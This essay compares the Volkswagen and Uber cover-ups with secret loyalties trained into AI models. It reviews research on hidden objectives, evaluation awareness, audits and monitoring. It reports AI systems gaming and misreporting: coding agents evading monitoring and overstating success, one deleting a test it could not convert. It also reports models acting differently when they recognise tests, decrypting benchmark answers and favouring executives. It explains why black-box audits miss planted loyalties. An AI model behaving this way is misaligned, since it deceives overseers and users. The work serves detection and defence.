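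Disclosures that hurt the company making them are more convincing evidence. Uber's new management made one when it revealed a breach that outsiders had not discovered. This shows that a change of leaders can end a concealment, at least when the new leaders bear little blame for it. Volkswagen's report of the deleted documents also hurt the company, which pleaded guilty to obstruction over them, but investigators were already looking for those records.

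For Greyball itself, little evidence exists either way, because no authority is known to have gained continuing access to Uber's tags.

### If the current leaders were the suspects

Thompson's agreement included safeguards against dishonest leaders. He could normally report a suspected defeat device to Volkswagen's general counsel, compliance chief or audit committee. If senior management was involved, the agreement directed him to report directly to the Department of Justice without telling the company. He also had to report any unjustified withholding of information. Before the term ended, the chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that Volkswagen had disclosed any new evidence of fraud or emissions violations, and a knowingly false statement would have exposed them to prosecution.

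While Thompson was assessing the Management Board's commitment, prosecutors in Braunschweig were investigating Herbert Diess and Hans Dieter Pötsch in the market manipulation case, which ended without a finding of guilt against either. Because the events dated from 2015, Thompson had no mandate to investigate them, so he had to judge the program without determining whether the company's leaders had broken the law.

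The monitor would also have been in a weak position against leaders who were still running a covert program. Volkswagen supplied most of the documents, knew what he had asked for and could claim privilege over the most sensitive files. He could interview employees but not search offices or compel testimony. His best chance would have been a frightened engineer who decided to talk, or a road test of a randomly chosen car. He arrived only after a guilty plea, so no monitor was present while the device was still secret.

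Uber's data breach shows why such a monitor would need original records. According to prosecutors, when Sullivan's staff wrote a summary of the breach for Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, Sullivan removed the details of what the hackers had taken. The summary would have misled a monitor too. The hackers' emails and the payment records would have revealed the breach, if the monitor could get them without going through Sullivan.

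## What the cases suggest about covert behavior ordered inside an AI company

Researchers who study secret loyalties want safeguards that work much earlier than Volkswagen's monitor did, because a leader could order staff to train hidden behavior into an AI model that millions of people use.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, published by Kwon and colleagues in May 2026, describes the problem of AI models that secretly serve a particular actor. It calls this actor the model's principal, which could be, for example, a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought, a research group, summarized the paper as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

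They describe such loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates. A narrow loyalty activates only on a trigger chosen in advance, such as a password. With a broad loyalty, the model judges in every conversation whether it could help the principal. The second dimension is how freely the model then acts. It might do one fixed thing, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, or choose whatever would best serve the principal.

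Volkswagen's software and Greyball were both narrow, with fixed triggers and fixed responses. The two cases are therefore most useful for understanding narrow loyalties, which researchers have already trained into publicly available models. Neither company had software that could look for its own opportunities to help the chief executive.

A model can also favor someone openly, for example because the developer's published rules require it. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties. They argue that detecting secret loyalties requires technical work, because these are designed to escape that scrutiny.

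### Three episodes at xAI

The closest public parallels all happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on his social network X. Two of them began with a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A developer can edit the prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Independent noted that they could find it because xAI, unlike some competitors, let users see the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk had not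 been involved. The company withdrew the instruction.

Early on May 14, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about a supposed white genocide in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt but did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. According to The Decoder, xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. In July, US lawmakers used their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) to ask which checks the company had introduced.

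That month xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison recorded an exchange about the Middle East in which Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Fast Company Middle East reported that xAI had not published a system card, the technical description developers usually release with a new model, and did not answer a request for comment.

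xAI soon explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said (Willison, 2025). Willison had already guessed that the behavior was unintended. xAI then told Grok to draw its answers from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (The Decoder, 2025).

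If that explanation is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody deliberately gave it one. The February instruction comes closer, since someone wrote it on purpose and it protected two named people, but it was poorly hidden because users could read the prompt.

xAI's explanations for February and May resemble Volkswagen's early claim that a few employees had acted alone. The resemblance is no evidence against xAI, because one person really can edit a prompt, whereas the diesel software took a department. But even if the explanations are accurate, they reveal weak controls. Twice in three months, someone changed what Grok told the public without proper review. A review that an employee could get around would be unlikely to stop the company's owner.

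Outsiders noticed all three episodes because they left visible signs: a readable instruction, irrelevant answers and a displayed search. If someone had trained the February preference into the model, users might have noticed a slant in its answers, but there would have been no written instruction for them to find.

### Pressure from the top

Volkswagen's leaders wanted to sell diesels in America, and Uber's wanted to launch in new cities. At an AI company, the equivalent motive could be a leader's dislike of what the model says. The Star describes Musk's efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025, after Musk had criticized Grok, xAI told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. This shows that a leader's wishes can quickly reach a system prompt, but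 because users could see the change, it doesn't show that staff would hide such a change.

The Volkswagen case only partly resembles an order to make an AI model favor the company's chief executive. Volkswagen's managers could tell themselves that they needed the device to sell the car at all. An order to favor the chief executive has no comparable business reason, so engineers might resist it more.

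Leaders might also get favorable treatment without asking for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models in simulated organizations. The results suggest that models reporting to a chief executive adjust their recommendations to that person's private interests, even without instructions. If this bias is common, it could hide a deliberate bias, much as the high on-road emissions of many European diesels made Volkswagen's look ordinary.

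### A small group of specialists

At an AI developer, the specialists would be the people who can change the system prompt, the post-training data or the reward rules. Post-training data shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text, and reward rules determine which answers score well in training. Banerjee and Aarne write that most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. They also think developers probably check this data less strictly than text from the public internet.

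This step matches well, and the group could be even smaller than Volkswagen's. An executive without the skill or access would need help from perhaps one engineer.

Dividing the work among more people does not necessarily help. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filters that screen training data among several teams so that no insider understands them all, but they concede that this concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. The diesel case suggests another weakness, since Volkswagen and Bosch could each treat the software's legality as the other's responsibility.

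### A harmless label

Developers have many legitimate reasons to shape what a model says about people and companies, such as avoiding defamation, correcting a political slant or having it speak well of their products. Someone could describe a rule that protected the chief executive as serving any of these purposes. Banerjee and Aarne write that human organizations already blur the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty".

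Greyball, which had real uses, is a closer match here than Volkswagen's "acoustic function". A reward rule for treating public figures fairly could likewise serve that purpose in most conversations and still favor one of those figures.

Safety research could provide cover for secretly giving a model loyalties. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build and study models with deliberate loyalties. An engineer caught with the training data for such a model could say that it belonged to the research. Developers could make that excuse harder to use by registering these experiments in advance and keeping their data separate.

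### Sign-off by people who answer to the leaders

Uber's lawyers reportedly approved Greyball while working for the chief executive whose expansion plans it served. Staff who run internal evaluations or approve releases at an AI company would be in a similar position if leaders can overrule them. Internal auditors are meant to be more independent because they report directly to the board.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was yet checking AI developers' governance in this way. Outside testers examined particular abilities of the models, and security certificates covered some technical controls. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors also examine who can halt a release and who can override a safeguard, but they acknowledge that auditors' independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving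 companies run by their founders. The pace of releases is another problem. They cite a 2024 estimate of one major release about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would see roughly one in three before it went out.

How well this step matches depends on each company's rules, most of which are not public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the checking.

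### A known test

Volkswagen knew the emissions test because the government published it. AI developers know their internal evaluations even better, because they write many of them.

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models in head-to-head comparisons, and it briefly came second. The public release of Llama 4 Maverick was a different version. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and revised its rules. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device, but it was closer to sending a specially prepared car to the laboratory, because no single model had to recognize the test. The name also hinted that the version was unusual.

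Some models can recognize when they are being tested. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A secretly loyal model might not need this ability, because a loyalty that activates only when the chief executive's interests come up will stay inactive if no evaluation involves them.

### Which safeguards would have caught Volkswagen or Uber

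Kwon and colleagues propose access controls on training systems under which nobody is trusted by default, including executives. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve model releases and changes to training data, and would record these decisions in logs that nobody can alter. They would also let users verify which model and system prompt they are using, and regularly compare the running model with the approved version.

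Kwon and colleagues also want developers to test models for loyalty to particular people and organizations. An auditor could ask a model the same questions about its developer's chief executive and comparable executives at other companies. They add that governments should get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the developer, because someone who can tamper with a model might also tamper with its monitor.

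Applied to Volkswagen and Uber, these ideas would have had very different results:

| Safeguard | Volkswagen | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Would have failed, because successive department heads agreed to the device | Would probably have failed, because lawyers reportedly approved Greyball |
| Logs that nobody can alter | Would have preserved records that employees deleted in 2015 | Would have let Portland check Uber's count of tags and refused rides |
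| Comparison with the approved version | Would have failed, because the cars ran the software Volkswagen had approved | Would have failed for the same reason |
| Tests for a named beneficiary | Would have added little, because regulators knew who gained from a pass | Would have added little, because inspectors already suspected Uber |
| Independent monitoring | Succeeded, when the West Virginia team measured cars on the road | Could have succeeded if inspectors had compared their screens with those of untagged riders |

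Several of these safeguards protect a company from an employee who breaks its rules. They would have helped in the February and May episodes at xAI, if the company's account is right. They help much less when the people who authorize changes want the covert behavior. A second approver helps only if that person can refuse the chief executive without losing the job, or can report the request to someone outside the company.

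Logs could deter people as well as help investigators, so they would be more useful than they may appear from the table. Volkswagen's managers might have hesitated to approve the device if they had known they could never erase the record of their approval. But someone outside the company would need the right to read the logs.

Tests for named beneficiaries suit AI models better than they would have suited cars, because the tester can ask a model about anyone. But testing many names produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests for loyalty to 25 people, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising an alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 percent. The auditor would have to recheck any alarm with new questions and control names. A developer's own staff might also leave the person who employs them off the list. Even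 a complete list would not guarantee success. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), asking models directly about a planted loyalty never exposed it, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

Another proposal would have developers report their internal controls to regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It suggests that companies submit most evidence about their defenses confidentially, so that insiders cannot exploit it. Such reports could mislead regulators, as Volkswagen's certification applications did for years. Prosecutors could at least bring charges over a false report, as they did over Volkswagen's false statements.

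### Would the government catch it?

One reason for optimism is that the US government uses AI companies' models itself. In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank FAI, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman write that the executive branch has "every incentive to catch" a model that favors its developer. They say the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testing teams can look for this problem.

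The argument has some force, because no government wants its analysts to depend on a model that serves a company's chief executive, and a large customer can switch to another supplier. Volkswagen admitted to using the defeat device only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

But people with a motive to look can still fail to find what is hidden. American regulators had strong reason to catch Volkswagen, yet they certified its cars for years because they tested them on rollers. Dillingham and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Auditors who could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that access.

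Government testers might also miss covert behavior aimed at other people. They would mainly check whether a model harms the government, whereas an executive might want it to give favorable answers to journalists, investors or voters. A developer could also give agencies a version without the covert behavior and release a different one to everyone else, much as Uber showed officials a different view of its app from the one customers saw. Testers would therefore also have to examine the public model.

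Dillingham and colleagues are more worried about the government. The executive branch has no similar incentive to look for AI models loyal to its own officials, and it has great influence over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each, and the Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips. A company hoping for better treatment might build in a preference for an administration without being ordered to. The government's evaluations are classified, so the public might never learn the results.

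They therefore propose an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programs. In the meantime, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models that congressional staff already use. They think developers might welcome this, because a company under political pressure to build in a hidden loyalty could truthfully reply that testers would discover it. That reason applies only to companies whose leaders want to refuse. A chief executive who wanted the loyalty would want to keep testers out, so an evaluator could not rely on voluntary access.

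## Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen could rent a car, measure a gas and compare the result with a legal limit, but an evaluator looking for a secret loyalty in an AI model cannot work in quite the same way. Most of the differences make concealment easier, but some help the investigator. Test recognition needs separate treatment because an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone building in that ability.

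### Reading weights instead of code

Contag and colleagues could show what Volkswagen's software did because the firmware contained the curves of its test profiles, which their program, CurveDiff, matched with the official test cycles. An AI model has no comparable block of code. Training adjusts billions of weights, and a tendency to favor one person would be spread across many of them, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Investigators have no established tool for finding such a tendency in the weights.

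The weights of closed AI models are also harder to get than Volkswagen's firmware, which the researchers could collect without asking the company. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, as Uber kept Greyball's code. Outsiders can study a model's weights only if its developer publishes them, as some do.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other groups, with different levels of access, tried to discover it. As summarized in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tools for interpreting the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors also identified the objective after finding the training data that had planted it. Training data is the closest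 thing to Bosch's function sheets, and concealment becomes much harder once an auditor has it. But an outside auditor usually has to ask the developer for the data, whereas enthusiasts were trading the function sheets online.

### A loyalty that seldom acts

Volkswagen's software had to work in hundreds of thousands of American cars that polluted on most drives, so measuring two of them was enough to raise suspicion. Greyball had to work in many cities, and each new city added employees who knew about it. An AI model with a narrow loyalty might act on it in one conversation out of thousands, and it would need no staff to do so.

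Lamerton and Roger tested how well such a loyalty can be hidden. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models encouraged such acts in about 70 percent of new conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 percent of those that did not, and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

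Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, varying what the auditors knew beforehand. They collected 30 responses from every model to each of five kinds of handwritten prompt, and an automated auditing agent ran 20 audits per model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Handwritten prompts | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties | No detections | No detections |
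| The condition that activates the loyalty | No detections | No detections |
| The politician | At most 17 percent of responses revealed the loyalty | Little difference from untrained models |
| Both | Treated as a check on a known loyalty, not an audit | Loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of audits |

The study used small models and small samples. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in the automated audits than in the researchers' own test conversations, even when the auditors knew everything about it. Some audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty was weak rather than well hidden. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable.

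Random sampling can easily miss a loyalty that rarely acts. Suppose that one ordinary conversation in 10,000 meets the condition and the model then acts 70 percent of the time. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 7 percent chance of seeing the model act on the loyalty, and would need to read about 10,000 for an even chance. The auditor would also have to recognize it. Rarity also limits what the principal gains, because a loyalty that seldom acts achieves little unless those few occasions are important.

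Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random training conversations looked. When about one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that got the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the three that did was. These counts are tiny, but a single worrying conversation could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that someone could write training data that looks harmless.

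### No unit and no limit

The West Virginia team's road results were alarming even though nobody knew the cause, because NOx emissions are measured in a standard unit and have a legal limit. A model's loyalty to its developer's chief executive has no such unit, and no regulator has set a limit on it.

Auditors can partly make up for this by comparing how a model treats different people. Lamerton and Roger repeated one of their checks with four other politicians in place of the one the model was loyal to. Their handwritten prompts drew out loyal behavior 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for the others. But Lamerton and Roger already knew the activation condition and had a short list of names that included the right one.

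An auditor also needs to know how the model would have behaved without the loyalty. In automated audits with full information, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70 percent of the time before Lamerton and Roger trained any loyalty into it, and only 40 percent of the time afterward. An auditor who saw only these two results might have accused the wrong model. Outsiders rarely have a clean version of a commercial model for comparison.

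Even if a model's bias could be measured, people could still disagree about whether it was too large. The German expert could judge Audi's acoustic function against a legal limit, but there is no such limit for bias in AI models. A loyalty is therefore easier to defend after someone has found it, because the developer can always say that the amount is harmless or that every company's product presents the company favorably.

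### Judgment in place of fixed rules

Once researchers had Volkswagen's curves, they could predict which drives would keep a car in test mode. Greyball's tag was similarly mechanical. A broadly loyal model would instead judge for itself when to help its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that investigators would then have no fixed trigger to reconstruct. They might see a suspicious answer once and fail to reproduce it, because the answer had depended on a detail that was missing from the second conversation.

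This flexibility also creates risks for the person who planted the loyalty. Volkswagen's engineers could put a car on rollers and confirm that the device worked. Nobody could check a model's judgment in every situation it might encounter, and extensive testing would create records and perhaps witnesses. The model might act at the wrong moment or explain its reasoning to a user, as Grok did when it displayed its search for Elon Musk's opinions. Even Lamerton and Roger's narrow models failed to act in about 30 percent of the conversations meant to activate them. A broad loyalty would probably be harder to find by searching for a trigger, but also more likely to be exposed by the model's own mistakes.

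### Test recognition that nobody built

Volkswagen deliberately built software to recognize emissions tests, but AI models can acquire evaluation awareness as a side effect of training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, reports that the company's o3 model wrote about being tested for alignment more often during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. The share of safety tests in which it did so rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that stage did not train it on such tests.

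The distinction may form even earlier. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six open-weight models. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, this separation existed before the developers had trained them to act as assistants. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses gave no sign that it was aware of being tested, so an auditor who relies on what a model writes would miss much of its evaluation awareness.

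In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest closed model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Volkswagen could not have relied on a device that confused tests with ordinary driving this often. The study measured only whether models could recognize tests, not whether they changed their behavior as a result.

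That second step is what made Volkswagen's software a defeat device, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. Three findings from November 2026 point in different directions:

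- **Better behavior when told of a test.** On LessWrong, an online forum, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported on a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author called the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.
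- **Worse behavior in tests.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially.
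- **Awareness without a known effect.** Anthropic reported that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

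Hsu and Arnesen's result is like a Volkswagen that polluted more in the lab test than on the road. It suggests that some models misread what a test is for, which distorts the measurement but does not conceal bad behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 looks more like the real Volkswagen diesels, but no one has shown that Anthropic wanted this, and the company publishes its measurements of evaluation awareness.

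The closest parallel to Volkswagen's test profiles is a model that identifies a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Here too, the model identified the test on its own, and the developer disclosed what it had done.

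On balance, acquired test recognition makes a secret loyalty easier to conceal. An executive who wanted one would not need to order a separate detector, so the order might consist only of the loyalty, which leaves less to find and fewer people to involve. Finding that the model recognized tests would also prove little, because honest developers' models do so too, whereas Volkswagen could not have explained its profile curves that way.

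It also weakens a safeguard that developers have already adopted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie release decisions to risk thresholds that depend partly on evaluations.

### Making tests and real use look alike

European officials responded to the gap between laboratory and road emissions by proposing random driving cycles and road tests, and AI researchers have proposed similar remedies. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests keeping descriptions of specific tests out of the text that models learn from, which would be like keeping the driving cycles secret. Cam admits that the case for this relies heavily on intuition.

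*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers a model that always behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use. Volkswagen's original software worked this way, with test mode as the default. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use resemble a test, so that the model stays unsure. Volkswagen refined its device because its engineers thought that cars stuck in test mode were wearing out. An AI model would not wear out, but the proposal would leave its hidden disposition in place.

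A closer equivalent of the road test is to test a model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent deployment, removing identifying details and using them to see how a new model would behave. Because real users wrote the prompts, the model could be less likely to recognize that it is being tested. But if a developer's leaders had ordered a loyalty built into the model, the developer would be testing itself. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore studied whether outsiders could run similar tests with public conversations.

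Outsiders have already measured some rare behavior in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent and of overstating success in about another 2 percent. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. Checking that claim against the code is easier than checking whether an answer about a chief executive is slightly too favorable.

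### When a bias might be an accident

Prosecutors could prove Volkswagen's intent from emails, briefings and the software itself. But a model can acquire a bias by accident, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's views and the results of *Loyalty Capture* suggest. An executive who had ordered a model to be trained to be loyal could therefore blame the training process, without inventing a cover like Volkswagen's "acoustic function".

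Whether people would believe that a model's loyalty arose by chance depends on the form of the loyalty. Few would believe it if the model encouraged extreme acts only for one politician and only under one condition, though such a narrow loyalty is hard to find. A mild tendency to praise the company's founder would be much easier to explain, because the founder probably appears often in the text the model learned from. That kind of general bias might be easy to notice but nearly impossible to blame on anyone.

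Proof of intent would have to come from outside the model. To plant a loyalty deliberately, someone has to change the training data, the reward rules or the model itself, and those changes can leave traces in logs and files. An accidental bias leaves no record of anyone planting it, so such traces help investigators tell the two apart, provided that the person who ordered the loyalty does not control the records.

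### More people asking questions

Outsiders can check an AI model's answers more easily than a car's emissions, which is probably the strongest difference in favor of detection. Volkswagen's customers drove the cars every day but had no instruments to measure the exhaust. Users of an AI model can read its answers, save them and compare them with other people's, and outsiders noticed all three xAI episodes. Researchers can also put thousands of questions to a model for little money, whereas the West Virginia team had to rent cars and drive them around California.

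It works best against loyalties that a model acts on often. At the rates from the earlier calculation, a model that held ten million conversations a day would act on the loyalty about 700 times a day. But each person would see only one odd answer and have no reason to connect it with the others. Users would be much more likely to notice a pattern if many of them published their conversations.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* lists several reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than an AI's own misaligned goals. Relatively few principals are plausible, so auditors can check them one by one. Different companies are also unlikely to plant the same loyalty, so one company's model can serve as a check on another's, as the BMW did for the Volkswagens in the West Virginia study.

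Comparing models with one another fails when they share a bias, for example because they learned from similar text or because one government pressed several developers for favorable treatment.

The Volkswagen and Uber scandals are weak evidence of how often covert programs succeed, and they may also be unrepresentative of covert loyalties in AI models. Both programs acted often and involved dozens of people, so outsiders could measure what the software did and reporters could find people to interview. A loyalty that acted rarely and needed only one engineer would be harder to discover in these ways.

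A clean audit might not be very reassuring. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and an audit would find it one time in five and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance only to about 4 percent. If the audit would find a loyalty four times in five, perhaps because the auditors had the training data and the weights, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1 percent.
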